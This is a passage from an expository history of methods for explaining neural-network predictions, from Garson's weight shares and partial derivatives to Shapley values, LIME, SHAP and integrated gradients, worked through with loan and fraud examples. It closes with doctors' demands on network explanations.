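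Researchers could also use such a table to identify a bad network. In *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, Kingston, Maier and Lambert wanted to compare the relationships a network had learned with what hydrologists knew about the physical process.

A network's weights contain information about how much each input matters, but in a form that few people can use. Mak and Blanning (1998), in *An Empirical Measure of Element Contribution in Neural Networks*, thought the problem was too much information. Some researchers drew the network with thicker lines for larger weights and different colours for positive and negative ones, but these diagrams soon become tangled. Others reduced the network to one number per input. *Feature Saliency Measures*, a 1997 survey, distinguishes measures based on the size of the weights from those based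 on how the output or the error changes when an input changes.

### Garson's shares

David Garson published the best-known weight-based measure in the magazine *AI Expert* in 1991. Let wᵢⱼ be the weight from input i into hidden unit j, and vⱼ the weight from that hidden unit to the output. As Mak and Blanning give the formula, each input first gets a total

Gᵢ = Σⱼ |vⱼ| × |wᵢⱼ| / Σₖ |wₖⱼ|

and its importance is Gᵢ divided by the sum of all the inputs' totals. In other words, each hidden unit has an importance equal to the size of its output weight, and divides this among the inputs in proportion to the size of their weights.

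A network with two inputs, x and z, and two hidden units, A and B, shows how this works:

| | Hidden unit A | Hidden unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight from x | 3 | 3 |
| Weight from z | 1 | −1 |
| Weight to output | 2 | −2 |

In each hidden unit, x has three-quarters of the total weight and z has one quarter. The totals are 0.75 × 2 + 0.75 × 2 = 3 for x and 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1 for z, so x has 75% of the importance and z has 25%.

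Kingston and colleagues describe a slightly different calculation under the same name. They multiply each input weight by the output weight, then divide by the sum of these products for the hidden unit. The output weight cancels out, so a hidden unit that barely affects the output counts as much as one that dominates it. The two versions agree in this example because the output weights are the same size. If x instead had weights of 3 and 1, z had weights of 1 and 3, and the output weights were 10 and 0.1, Mak and Blanning's formula would give x about 75%, while the other version would give it 50%.

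### Keeping the signs

Garson's method uses absolute values, so it can't show whether an input raises or lowers the output. Kingston and colleagues point out a worse consequence. If an input raises the output through one hidden unit and lowers it through another, the two effects should partly cancel, but Garson's method adds them together. The connection-weight sum keeps the signs:

Cᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ

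For x this gives 3 × 2 + 3 × (−2) = 0, and for z it gives 1 × 2 + (−1) × (−2) = 4. So x, which had 75% of the importance under Garson's method, now has none.

To find out which is closer to the truth, we can run the network. Suppose both hidden units and the output unit have a bias of zero, and that x and z are measured as differences from their averages. The network then gives these probabilities:

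| | x = −1 | x = 0 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = 1 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| z = 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| z = −1 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the class depends only on whether z is above or below average. The connection-weight sum therefore describes this network's classifications better, and a scientist who relied on Garson's ranking would pick the wrong variable. But x still affects the probability. When z is 1, moving x away from its average in either direction lowers the probability from 0.72 to 0.55, which would change the class if the cut-off were 0.6. Its connection-weight sum of zero means only that x doesn't consistently raise or lower the output.

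Both formulas also ignore the biases. If the hidden units had biases of 2 and −2, x would affect the output even when z is average. The output probability would be 0.82 at x = 0 and 0.63 at x = 1 or −1, but the Garson shares and the connection-weight sums would not change.

### Slopes and profiles

Mak and Blanning's main objection to the weight-based measures was that they leave out what happens inside the hidden units. A large weight has little effect if the hidden unit is already close to 0 or 1, where the sigmoid is nearly flat. The chain rule takes this into account. It gives the partial derivative, which is the rate at which the output changes with one input while the others stay fixed:

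∂y/∂xᵢ = y(1 − y) × Σⱼ vⱼ hⱼ(1 − hⱼ) wᵢⱼ

The term hⱼ(1 − hⱼ) is the slope of the hidden unit. In the lender's network it is about 0.105 for an applicant with one or two adverse facts but only 0.002 for an applicant with three, which is why the third fact made so little difference. Mak and Blanning averaged this slope over the training cases and included it in the connection-weight sum.

Other researchers calculated the whole derivative for every case in the data set. Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2022), in *NeuralSens*, a paper on software for this purpose, summarise the results with the mean, the standard deviation and the root mean square:

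mean = (1/N) Σₙ sₙ

root mean square = √((1/N) Σₙ sₙ²)

where sₙ is the derivative for case n and N is the number of cases. The choice of summary can reverse the ranking. Suppose the data for the network above consist of the four cases in which x and z are each 1 or −1. The derivative for z is 0.06 in all four. The derivative for x is 0.13 in two cases and −0.13 in the other two, so its mean is zero but its root mean square is 0.13. By the mean, z matters more, and by the root mean square, x does. Both are correct, since x has the stronger effect on the probability near these four points but no consistent direction.

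Derivatives also depend on units, so a variable recorded in metres has a derivative 100 times as large as the same variable recorded in centimetres. Pizarroso and colleagues therefore advise putting all inputs on a common scale first. Derivatives suit yes/no inputs less well, such as whether an applicant owns property, because these inputs cannot change by a small amount.

The profile method, introduced by Sovan Lek and colleagues in 1996, varies one input from its lowest to its highest value while the others stay fixed, and plots the output instead of reducing the network to a single number. It repeats this with the other inputs fixed at different levels. Beck's *Package 'NeuralNetTools'*, the manual for a free program in the statistical language R, lists six default levels: the minimum, the 20th, 40th, 60th and 80th percentiles, and the maximum.

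In the example, the profile of x is a hump when z is 1, a flat line when z is 0 and a dip when z is −1. These three curves show what x does, which none of the single numbers does. The drawback is the number of curves to read, since a network with ten inputs and six levels produces 60.

### Testing against chance

Even a network trained on meaningless data will have some weights that are larger than others. Olden and Jackson (2002), in *Illuminating the "black box"*, introduced a test for whether an input's contribution is larger than chance would produce. The version that Kingston and colleagues used works as follows:

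1. Train the network on the real data and record each input's connection-weight sum.
2. Shuffle the target values among the cases, which destroys any real relationship between inputs and targets.
3. Train a new network on the shuffled data and record the sums again.
4. Repeat the shuffling and training many times.
5. Treat an input as significant if its original sum is larger than 95% of its sums from the shuffled data. A negative sum has to be compared by its size.

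Kingston and colleagues tried this on an artificial series in which they knew the right answer. They generated each value from three earlier ones:

xₜ = 0.3xₜ₋₁ − 0.6xₜ₋₄ − 0.5xₜ₋₉ + random noise

The network began with the previous 15 values as inputs and five hidden units. After each round of the test, the researchers removed the inputs and hidden units that had failed and retrained the network. With backpropagation, this took seven rounds and left exactly the right three inputs. It also left no hidden units, which was correct because the formula is a simple weighted sum. The final connection-weight sums were 0.27, −0.69 and −0.57, close to the true values. This is a good result, but the case was easy because an ordinary regression could have represented the same formula.

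The test is also only as reliable as the measure it uses. In the two-unit example, x has a connection-weight sum of zero, so x would fail the test even though the network uses it.

### Which method ranks inputs correctly?

Early comparisons showed that the methods disagreed but couldn't show which was right. Mak and Blanning trained a network on the judgments of 36 MBA students about whether a company should launch a new product, given seven yes/no facts. Logistic regression and two other standard methods all ranked expected growth in demand first. Garson's measure, Mak and Blanning's own measure and an earlier signed measure all ranked the firm's position in its industry first. Garson's measure ranked the firm's financial strength second, while the other two ranked the cost of developing the market second. Mak and Blanning suspected that the network's nonlinearity explained the difference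 from regression, but said the reasons weren't clear.

*Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables* (Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek, 2003) compared seven methods on a real ecological problem, predicting the density of brown trout nests from habitat features.

| Method | How it works | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Partial derivatives | Calculates the slope of the output for each input | Most useful, with the most complete results |
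| Profile | Varies one input with the others fixed | Second, because it shows the shape of each effect |
| Perturbation | Disturbs one input at a time | Ranks inputs well but is unstable |
| Weights | Uses the connection weights | Ranks inputs well but is unstable |
| Improved stepwise (two versions) | Removes an input from a trained network, or fixes it at its mean | Differences between inputs not clear enough |
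| Classical stepwise | Adds or removes inputs and measures the change in error | Poorest |

Gevrey and colleagues could judge the methods only by qualities such as completeness and stability, because nobody knew how much each habitat feature actually mattered to the trout. A method could be complete and stable and still rank the features incorrectly.

Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, made this criticism and repeated the comparison with simulated data. They had built the relationships into the data, so they could compare each method's ranking with the true one. The connection-weight sum had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ranking, while the other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74. It was also the only method that consistently ranked all the variables correctly. Garson's method did worst, although ecologists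 used it most.

The design was a clear improvement, but it didn't settle which method was better. In another simulation, Fischer (2015) found Garson's method preferable to the connection-weight sum in every sample, and argued that most earlier comparisons had shared the same methodological faults. Both results may be right for their own data. Keeping the signs should help when each variable consistently raises or lowers the outcome, but if a variable's effect changes direction, as the effect of x does in the two-unit network, positive and negative contributions can cancel and hide a variable that matters.

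Olden and colleagues also scored the methods against the relationships in the data rather than against what each network had learned. If a network learned the wrong relationship, a method that described it faithfully would score lower. Zhou found the same conflict between fidelity and accuracy in extracted rules. This conflict is a reason not to treat 0.92 as a measure of how well the connection-weight sum describes networks.

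### Different weights, same predictions

Warren Sarle, a statistician at the software company SAS, was sceptical of the literature. The neural-nets FAQ, a collection of answers for users of neural networks, refers readers to a separate note by Sarle on measuring the importance of inputs because the answer is too long to include. The same entry links to a bibliography of research, with the advice "don't believe everything you read in those papers".

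His note was still in use years later. On the company's forum, a user named rboire proposed measuring each input's importance by adding up its absolute weights and dividing by the total. An expert replied with a link to Sarle's note and objected that completely different sets of weights can produce the same model.

Suppose we add two hidden units to the two-unit network, each with a weight of 10 from z, none from x, and the same bias. Their output weights are 5 and −5, so they always cancel. Every prediction stays the same, but Garson's share for x falls from 75% to 21%. This doesn't affect the connection-weight sums, but adding a different unit can. A hidden unit with a weight of 10 from x, a bias of −100 and an output weight of 5 is always off as long as x stays between −2 and 2. It does nothing, yet it raises the connection-weight sum for x from 0 to 50. The partial derivatives hardly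 change in either case.

Training would rarely produce anything so extreme, but Kingston and colleagues seem to have found a milder example. One of their networks still had all 15 inputs and two hidden units. Its largest connection-weight sums, about 3.5 each, were for the values from 12 and 13 steps earlier, which had no role in generating the series. The sums for the three inputs that did have a role were between 0.9 and 1.3 in size. Yet the network's error was 0.542, compared with 0.544 for the network with only those three inputs, and the plotted outputs of the two networks were almost the same.

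Kingston and colleagues concluded that the larger network had learned the wrong relationship and that its error score did not show this. They may be partly right, but the plots could hardly have coincided if the two irrelevant inputs had affected the output so strongly. The sums probably exaggerated the influence of those inputs, perhaps because the inputs fed a hidden unit that was nearly always on or off.

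Partial derivatives can be misleading when inputs are correlated. Suppose two gauges measure the depth of a stream and always agree. One network might multiply the first gauge's reading by 4 and ignore the second. Another might multiply both by 2, and a third might multiply the first by 7 and the second by −3. All three make the same predictions on the data, but their derivatives differ, and in the third network a higher reading on the second gauge appears to lower the output. Pizarroso and colleagues state that the derivatives will be the same however the network was trained, provided that it predicts precisely enough. That is false in this example and doubtful whenever inputs are strongly correlated.

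The other methods fail differently on the two gauges. In stepwise elimination, removing either one does not make the predictions worse, so both look unimportant. The profile method varies one gauge while holding the other fixed, so it runs the network on streams that cannot exist, much as Trepan did with its invented applicants. Beck's partial remedy is to find natural clusters in the data and fix the other inputs at the centre of each cluster. The fixed values are then realistic together, but the varied input may still not fit them.

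Breiman's 100 training runs suggest that the ranking of inputs may change even without strong correlations. A scientist can train many networks and see which parts of the ranking persist, but can't simply average the connection-weight sums. NeuralNetTools' *Variable importance using connection weights* warns against comparing the values between models, since their scale depends on each network's weights.

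### Importance to the model and importance in nature

Even a stable ranking may not show a scientist which inputs cause the outcome. Suppose a network predicts trout nests mainly from water temperature, but temperature helps only because cold streams tend to have more of the gravel where trout spawn. The ranking would describe the network correctly and help someone predict nests with fewer measurements, but a manager who cooled the water would not increase the number of trout.

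Covert, Lundberg and Lee, in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020), distinguish a variable's predictive value to a particular model from its predictive value in general. With the two gauges, a network may depend heavily on one even though the other would have worked just as well. Whether a variable causes the outcome is a separate question. *Marginal vs Conditional VIM* (2025) notes that researchers have used newer importance measures to look for risk factors for suicidal thoughts, but that it is not yet clear whether such measures can quantify a causal relationship. Cox raised a similar objection to Breiman, and a better formula for importance would not resolve it.

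### Use in 2025 and 2026

Scientists still use the old measures, partly because free software made them convenient. Beck wrote in *NeuralNetTools* (2018) that no open-source programming environment had previously offered these techniques. Beck's package calculates Garson's shares, connection-weight sums and Lek's profiles. Its last release was in January 2022, according to RDocumentation's *NeuralNetTools* (2022), but Ecosyste.ms' *NeuralNetTools* counted 4,110 downloads in one month in spring 2026. Downloads are only a rough guide to how many people use the package, since one person may install it many times.

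Specialists now have better tools for most purposes. Derivatives take longer to calculate than either weight-based measure, but Pizarroso and colleagues prefer them because they account for the input values and the slopes of the hidden units. Many researchers have moved to measures that work with any model, such as the one Breiman introduced for random forests, which ranks variables by how much the prediction error changes.

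Researchers often combine old and new methods. *Regulation of Tetraspanin CD63 in Chronic Myeloid Leukemia (CML)*, a 2025 study, trained a small network to relate the activity of five genes in single cells to patients' prognosis. It ranked the genes with Garson's method, which Olden and colleagues had ranked last more than 20 years earlier, and used Lek's profiles to show the shape of the genes' effects. It also applied LIME, a newer method that fits a simple model around one case at a time, to 25 randomly chosen cells, because a ranking for the whole data set can't show why the network gave a particular cell its result.

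## Explaining a single decision by its inputs, compared with explaining it by a rule

Suppose the lender refuses an applicant who wants a long loan and has low savings but owns property. Garson's method gives a third of the importance to each of the three adverse facts (a long loan, low savings and no property) because their weights into the hidden unit are equal. The lender would have to give every applicant this same explanation, including those it accepted. The explanation also includes a lack of property, which can't have counted against her because she owns some.

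An explanation of her refusal has to start from the values on her application. It also needs a comparison, because a value can raise or lower a probability only relative to what the network would otherwise have returned. Methods that attribute a single decision to its inputs differ mainly in what they compare the case with.

### Changing each input slightly

The simplest comparison is between an applicant and an almost identical one. In *Neural Nets Tell Why*, an April 1991 article for programmers, Klimasauskas raised and lowered each input slightly to estimate the slope of the output. In his made-up example, a credit network scores an applicant 0.3, and approval requires 0.5.

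| Change to the application | New output |
|---|---|
| Income up 10% | 0.60 |
| Income down 10% | 0.15 |
| Expenses up 10% | 0.25 |
| Expenses down 10% | 0.40 |
| Owns a home instead of renting | 0.31 |

Klimasauskas concluded that low income was the main reason for the refusal and high expenses a secondary one. He warned that an input may be important even if a small change in it has no effect, because outputs mostly change near a boundary between classes. He suggested increasing the change until it affected the output.

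Partial derivatives, which measure the effect of small changes in the inputs, explain the lender's network badly. For the refused applicant, the derivatives of all three inputs are about 0.15, so the method gives as much weight to a lack of property, which is not true of her, as to each of the two adverse facts that are. A slope of 0.15 also implies that healthy savings would lower her probability of a bad loan from 0.95 to 0.80, when they would actually lower it to 0.05. For an applicant with all three adverse facts, the derivatives are about 0.001, which wrongly implies that none of those facts matters.

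### Reason codes

HNC Software sold neural networks that detected credit card fraud. Its system could attach reason codes to a score. These were short standard statements of the main factors behind the score. One of the company's patents, *Fraud detection using predictive modeling* (Gopinathan, Biafore and colleagues, 1998), describes the screen that a fraud analyst used. It displayed the score, the explanations derived from the reason codes, and the customer's transactions over the past day, week and six months, so the analyst could check the reasons against those transactions.

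Gopinathan and colleagues preferred to find the main inputs with a method from another HNC patent, Levey's *Neural network having expert system functionality* (1995). The method compares the network's output with the output the network would give if one input were unknown. An unknown quantity usually takes its average value, and an unknown yes/no fact takes a value halfway between yes and no. The difference between the two outputs is the input's contribution. The program scales the contributions so that the largest is 100, then sorts the inputs into those that support the decision, those that oppose it, and those that contribute too little to matter.

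Levey tried this on a loan network with 13 inputs and three hidden units. For one approved applicant, four factors significantly favoured approval, led by the figure for new accounts, and one, the applicant's time in the credit file, counted against it. For each input, the program adjusted only the totals that input fed into, which took 6 weights instead of the 42 needed to run the whole network again.

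The method also works for the lender's refused applicant. If either her savings or the length of the loan is unknown, the probability of a bad loan falls from 0.95 to 0.50. If her property is unknown, it rises slightly, to 0.98. The program would therefore explain the refusal by the long loan and the low savings.

Titan (1998), in *Fast explanations of scored observations*, a later HNC patent, objected that replacing inputs one at a time was too slow for card transactions, which could arrive at a rate of tens of thousands an hour. A network with 100 inputs would need 100 extra runs for each transaction. Levey's shortcut reduces that cost, but Titan also thought that scores for made-up cases could be very unreliable if the transaction was unlike those the developers had used to build the network. His alternative did most of the work in advance:

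1. For each input, sort past transactions by value and divide them into as many as 20 bins.
2. Average the network's scores in each bin, and attach a phrase to the bin, such as "The amount of the transaction is too high."
3. When a new transaction arrives, look up the average score for the bin that each of its inputs falls into.
4. Report the phrase for the bin whose average is closest to the transaction's actual score, followed by the next closest.

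If the eight possible applications are equally common, the lender's network gives an average score of 0.73 to people who want long loans, 0.73 to those with low savings and 0.27 to those who own property. The refused applicant's score is 0.95, so this method also identifies the right two facts.

However, Titan's method doesn't test whether the network used an input. Suppose the application form also asks about a telephone, the answer has no effect on the network's score, and nine in ten applicants without a telephone have at least two adverse facts. Applicants without a telephone then have an average score of about 0.86. This is closer to 0.95 than the average for either of the real reasons, so the lender would wrongly tell a refused applicant that the main reason was having no telephone. The fault matters less to a fraud analyst, who mainly wants to know what is suspicious about a transaction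 before ringing the cardholder.

### Removing a fact, and sharing out the credit

Academic researchers wanted a definition of an input's contribution that would work for any classifier. In 2008, Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko defined it as the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction when that input takes other values. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) summarises their proposal.

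With yes/no facts, the simplest version is to switch off one adverse fact and measure how the probability changes. For the refused applicant, removing either the long loan or the low savings lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.05. Each fact therefore contributes 0.91, calculated from the unrounded probabilities. Owning no property contributes nothing because there is nothing to remove.

Removing one fact at a time gives a misleading explanation for an applicant with all three adverse facts. Removing any one of them lowers the probability only from 0.98 to 0.95, so each appears to contribute 0.03, but removing all three would lower it to 0.02. Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate the problem with the logical expression "1 OR 1". Its value is still 1 if either number is hidden, so hiding one number at a time makes both seem irrelevant.

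They solved it with the Shapley value, a formula from 1953 for dividing the winnings of a group among its members:

φᵢ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i. Here n is the total number of inputs, s is the number in S, and v(S) is how far the prediction moves when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change that an input makes to the prediction when the inputs become known one at a time in random order.

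To explain the decision on the applicant with three adverse facts, we start from an application with none, where the probability is 0.02. Adding the first fact raises it by 0.03, the second by 0.91 and the third by 0.03. Each fact comes second in a third of the possible orders, so its average contribution over all the orders is about 0.32. The three contributions add up to the rise from 0.02 to 0.98.

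The Shapley value is the only division with these four properties: the shares add up to the total, inputs with identical effects get equal shares, an input that never changes anything gets zero, and the shares for two games played together are the sums of the shares for each. These properties do not determine what to compare the applicant with. Štrumbelj and Kononenko average over all possible values of the unknown inputs, so they start from 0.50, the average for the eight possible applications, and each of the three facts gets only 0.16. Both answers are correct for the comparisons they use.

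The methods give these contributions to the probability of a bad loan:

| Method | Long loan (first applicant) | Low savings (first applicant) | Property (first applicant) | Each fact (applicant with all three) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial derivative | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| Removing one fact | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Shapley value, compared with no adverse facts | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.32 |
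| Shapley value, compared with the average | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.16 | 0.16 |

The −0.16 means that owning property counted in the first applicant's favour, which is true when the comparison includes people who own none.

An exact calculation has to consider every subset of the inputs, so, like the subset search for rules, it soon takes too long as the number of inputs grows. Štrumbelj and Kononenko avoided this by sampling. To estimate the contribution of input i, their program draws a random order of the inputs and a random made-up case, replaces the values of the inputs that come before i in that order with those of the real case, and records how much the prediction changes when input i is replaced too. At most about 65,000 samples per input are needed for 99% of the estimates to fall within 0.01 of the exact value, however many inputs there are.

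Štrumbelj and Kononenko tested the method on 23 data sets with eight kinds of classifier, including neural networks. About 1,000 samples per input were enough for fairly small errors, and nearly all explanations took less than a minute on an ordinary laptop. For a heart rhythm data set with 279 inputs, however, one explanation could take over an hour. They also let a network over-fit random data, and the method revealed the useless patterns it had learned. In Zhou's terms, the explanations were meant to have fidelity to the model, not accuracy. The experiments confirmed that sampling approximates Shapley values well, but Štrumbelj and Kononenko acknowledged that the usefulness of the explanations was more subjective.

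### The same refusal explained by a rule

The rule for the first applicant is "if the loan runs over 12 months and savings are low, then bad loan". It names the same two facts as the better attributions, but it also lets her predict that the lender will refuse anyone else with those two facts, whether or not they own property. She can't predict this from her attributions, because low savings contributed 0.47 to her result but would contribute only 0.03 for someone with no other adverse fact.

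If the lender has recorded her savings wrongly, she could find the mistake from either explanation. The rule also states a policy, which she could dispute as unfair even if the facts are right. Attributions give her less to dispute, since "0.47 for low savings" doesn't show how the lender treats low savings in general.

Attributions are most misleading about what the applicant should change. Her low savings contributed 0.31 compared with the average, so she might expect that building up her savings would reduce the probability from 0.95 to 0.64 and that the lender would still refuse her. The probability would actually fall to 0.05, and the lender would accept her.

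A single rule can mislead too. The same rule applies to the applicant with all three adverse facts. If she builds up her savings because of it, the lender will refuse her again because of the long loan and the lack of property. Three equal attributions of 0.32 would at least have shown her that property mattered. The full rule, "at least 2 of 3", avoids the problem, but few networks have a full rule that short.

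Levey's patent explained the decision on one loan applicant in both ways. Besides calculating each input's contribution, his program looked for a set of known inputs that guaranteed the decision. It treated the least important input as unknown, checked whether any possible value could now change the decision, and continued with the next input until the decision was no longer certain. Eleven of the approved applicant's 13 inputs were known, and ten of those were needed to guarantee approval. A rule made from this set would have ten conditions, while the attribution listed only four main factors in favour. The four factors are easier to read but would not have guaranteed approval on their own.

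The two explanations also rank different inputs highest. New accounts contributed most to the output, while payments currently 30 days overdue and the number of credit inquiries contributed most to making the approval certain. A customer given only one of these rankings could easily mistake it for the complete explanation.

### LIME and SHAP

The best-known successors are LIME, from 2016, and SHAP, from 2017. LIME generates many variations on a case, runs them through the model, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving the closest variations the most influence. The coefficients of that sum are the explanation. LIME resembles Klimasauskas's small changes, but it changes many inputs together. SHAP estimates Shapley values. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) traces SHAP's definition to earlier work. One version, KernelSHAP,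 fills in the missing inputs with values from a set of background cases, as *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes.

Like Trepan, both methods run the model on made-up cases, some of which may be impossible. A dishonest lender can exploit this by building a model that discriminates against real applicants but treats the made-up ones fairly, so the explanations look harmless.

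*Explainable AI in Fraud Detection*, by FICO, the company that absorbed HNC, compares LIME with FICO's own Reason Reporter, which works like Titan's method. On a sample of high-scoring transactions, the two gave the same top three reasons in 11% of cases and agreed on two of the three in 53%. In one case LIME gave the rate of declined PINs as a reason, although no PINs had been declined. FICO was judging its own product, but this criticism of LIME is plausible, because a method based on local changes can give something absent from the case as a reason, just as the partial derivative did with the first applicant's lack of property. However, agreement with Reason Reporter is a poor test of LIME, since Titan's method can select an input that has no effect on the network's output.

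LIME and SHAP also disagree with each other. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared their overall rankings of the 17 inputs to a credit-risk model. Their top-ten lists shared eight inputs, though two random lists of ten would share about six. The two methods' orderings of the shared inputs were only weakly related, and LIME's top input, owning a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. A lender that reports only the top few reasons could therefore give different ones depending on which method it uses.

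A single method can give different explanations of the same decision. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, explained a prediction of one person's income first with exact ages and then with ages grouped into 12 ranges. The model was the same, but age fell from the most important input to the fifth. In other cases its rank moved by as many as 20 places. A lender worried about a lawsuit could look for a grouping that makes age seem unimportant, and each grouping would look like an ordinary choice by a data analyst. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* found that grouping numbers also changes LIME's attributions while hardly changing the fit of its simple model, so a good fit does not protect against this problem.

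*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared different models of credit card default in Taiwan and found that SHAP ranked the strongest and weakest inputs consistently, but not those in between. This is a problem for lenders, which usually have to give several reasons for a refusal and may have only one or two clearly strong ones.

The choice of comparison is still unsettled. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) compares a refused applicant with real applicants who passed, and swaps related facts as a block so that they stay consistent. The contributions add up exactly to the difference in score, but as the paper points out, this does not prove that the lender chose suitable people for the comparison. A large contribution from the block on revolving credit also doesn't show whether the problem was a high balance or a low limit.

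### An exact Shapley value can mislead

Better estimates would not remove every problem. Létoffé and colleagues give a small model with two yes/no inputs:

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

When both inputs are 1, the first alone guarantees an output of 1, so changing the second makes no difference. Yet the exact SHAP scores are 0 for the first input and 0.25 for the second. Fixing the first input at 1 before the second is fixed raises the average output from 0.75 to 1, while fixing it afterward lowers the average from 1.25 to 1. The first input's score is the average of these two changes, which cancel.

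The SHAP scores correctly divide the difference between 0.75 and 1, but a person who read the zero as "this input made no difference" would be wrong. *The Explanation Game* (2025) explains how to build such examples by adjusting the model's outputs for cases unlike the one being explained. The examples prove that a score of zero is not safe evidence that an input was irrelevant, though they don't show how often a relevant input scores zero in practice.

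Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping Shapley's way of dividing credit but basing it on sets of inputs that guarantee the decision, much like the sets Levey's program looked for. One simple version scores a set 1 if it guarantees the decision and 0 if it doesn't. For the lender's first applicant, the long loan and the low savings then each get half the credit, and property gets none. For the applicant with all three adverse facts, each fact gets a third. This combines the two approaches by deriving attributions from rules.

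### Why attribution worked on larger networks

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general, as Golea had shown for many cases of rule extraction. But a Shapley value is an average, so a program can estimate it from a sample, which wouldn't be enough to prove a rule. Attribution therefore became practical on large networks because researchers accepted approximate answers.

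Researchers could also use the gradients from backpropagation, which cover all the inputs at once. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* applies this to a 22-layer network that recognises objects in photographs. Each image has 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 inputs. The network gave one image a score of 0.999961 out of 1 for containing a fireboat, but the gradients multiplied by the pixel values summed to only 0.000046. The sum was so small because the output had flattened out, as it does in the lender's network when all three adverse facts are present.

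Integrated gradients solves this by darkening the image in steps until it is black, averaging the gradients over all the versions, and multiplying the average by the pixel values. The code uses 50 steps by default. The results add up to roughly the difference between the scores for the real image and the black one. On the lender's network, with no adverse facts as the starting point, the method gives 0.32 for each of the three facts, the same as the Shapley value.

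Attributions for an image are also easier to read than rules. A program can display 150,528 attributions as a picture in which the important pixels are bright, and a person can see at a glance whether those pixels lie on the boat. A rule with conditions on thousands of pixels would be unreadable even if it were exactly right. Rules also get longer as the behavior they describe gets more complex, while an attribution always has one number per input.

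An attribution is convenient, but it leaves out how the inputs combine. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog acknowledges that its method provides no information about this. For the lender's network, an attribution omits the rule "at least 2 of 3", which is the whole policy. FICO's *Making Interpretable Neural Networks More Explainable* (2025) still describes hidden layers as very challenging to explain fully, and proposes training networks so that each hidden unit comes with reasons a person can read.

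## What doctors and other experts asked of a network's explanation

Doctors and medical researchers who wrote about neural networks around 2000 complained that the networks gave no reasons a doctor could weigh against their own judgment, that nobody had tested them in clinical trials, and that nobody knew who would be liable for a mistake. Better explanations would give doctors reasons to consider when deciding whether to overrule a network, but they could not replace a trial or settle who was liable.

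### Reasons to weigh against a doctor's own

Jeremy Wyatt, a British researcher in medical computing, co-wrote a 1990 paper on how to evaluate black boxes as medical aids. In a 1995 editorial in *The Lancet*, he questioned the accuracy of neural networks, their main selling point. *Clinical applications of artificial neural networks* (Dybowski and Gant, 2001) quotes his figures from StatLog, a large European project that compared classification methods on 22 data sets. A network was the most accurate method on only one, a DNA data set. Traditional statistical methods did best on 15, including all three medical data sets. Dybowski and Gant also report the StatLog researchers' conclusion that networks, used with care, were the best or close to the best in nearly all cases. Both statements can be true if networks often came a close second.

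Dybowski and Gant describe three things a doctor might want from a model: a summary of how each input affects the output, a complete set of if-then rules, or a chain of steps from one patient's findings to the result. Logistic regression provides the summary, and a decision tree provides the rules. The chain of steps most resembles MYCIN's answers to WHY and HOW, and neither rule extraction nor attribution provided it.

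Dybowski and Gant did not think a model always needed any of these. Doctors would generally approve of using a statistical model if tests showed that it predicted well for a wide range of patients and someone kept checking its performance. Dybowski and Gant asked why networks should be treated differently. They thought a readable model was most useful to people who wanted to learn something from it, or to spot an error when the model contradicted known facts.

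The last chapter of the book, by Gant, the barrister Susan Rodway and Wyatt, is stricter. It lists what a model needs for each use, and each use also requires everything above it in the list. In shortened form:

| Use of the model | Added requirements |
|---|---|
| Guiding health policy | Accuracy to within about 50% |
| Guiding research | Agreement with most experimental results |
| Teaching students | Plausible scenarios and explanations |
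| Guiding the care of groups of patients | High accuracy for groups, in other hospitals too |
| Choosing low-risk tests or treatments for one patient | Reasonably reliable probabilities, and an explicit model with explanations |
| Making high-risk choices for one patient | Highly reliable probabilities |

By this standard, a health authority could use a black box to plan its services, but a doctor could not use one to choose even a low-risk treatment. Yet Gant, Rodway and Wyatt also write that being a black box is "probably of no consequence", because people accept human experts who cannot easily give reasons. An experienced pathologist, for example, recognises the important features of a tissue sample instantly. Some pathologists can explain how they do it, often with an explanation constructed afterwards, but most admit that it is simply a learned skill.

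These two positions are hard to reconcile unless networks do only the kind of work that experts can't explain either. Gant, Rodway and Wyatt thought networks were best suited to such work. A network could filter raw data, such as an image, and people would then interpret the result and decide what to do.

### Thousands of papers and no trials

To find out whether anyone was using networks to treat patients, Gant, Rodway and Wyatt searched Medline, a large index of medical research, for the period from January 1993 to March 2000. They found 3,101 articles on neural networks. Medline classified 61 of these as clinical trials, but all 61 used existing data, and none of the abstracts suggested that a doctor had acted on a network's output. The search could have missed some trials, since searches of this kind normally find only 50–60% of them. Still, none of the 68 randomised trials of reminders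 and other computerised advice published since 1976 involved a network, though doctors were evidently willing to test advice from other computer programs.

Unlike an explanation, a trial can show whether patients do better when their doctors see the network's output. Gant, Rodway and Wyatt point out that even a network that always makes the right diagnosis may not help if doctors already choose the best drugs. Doctors may also ignore good advice.

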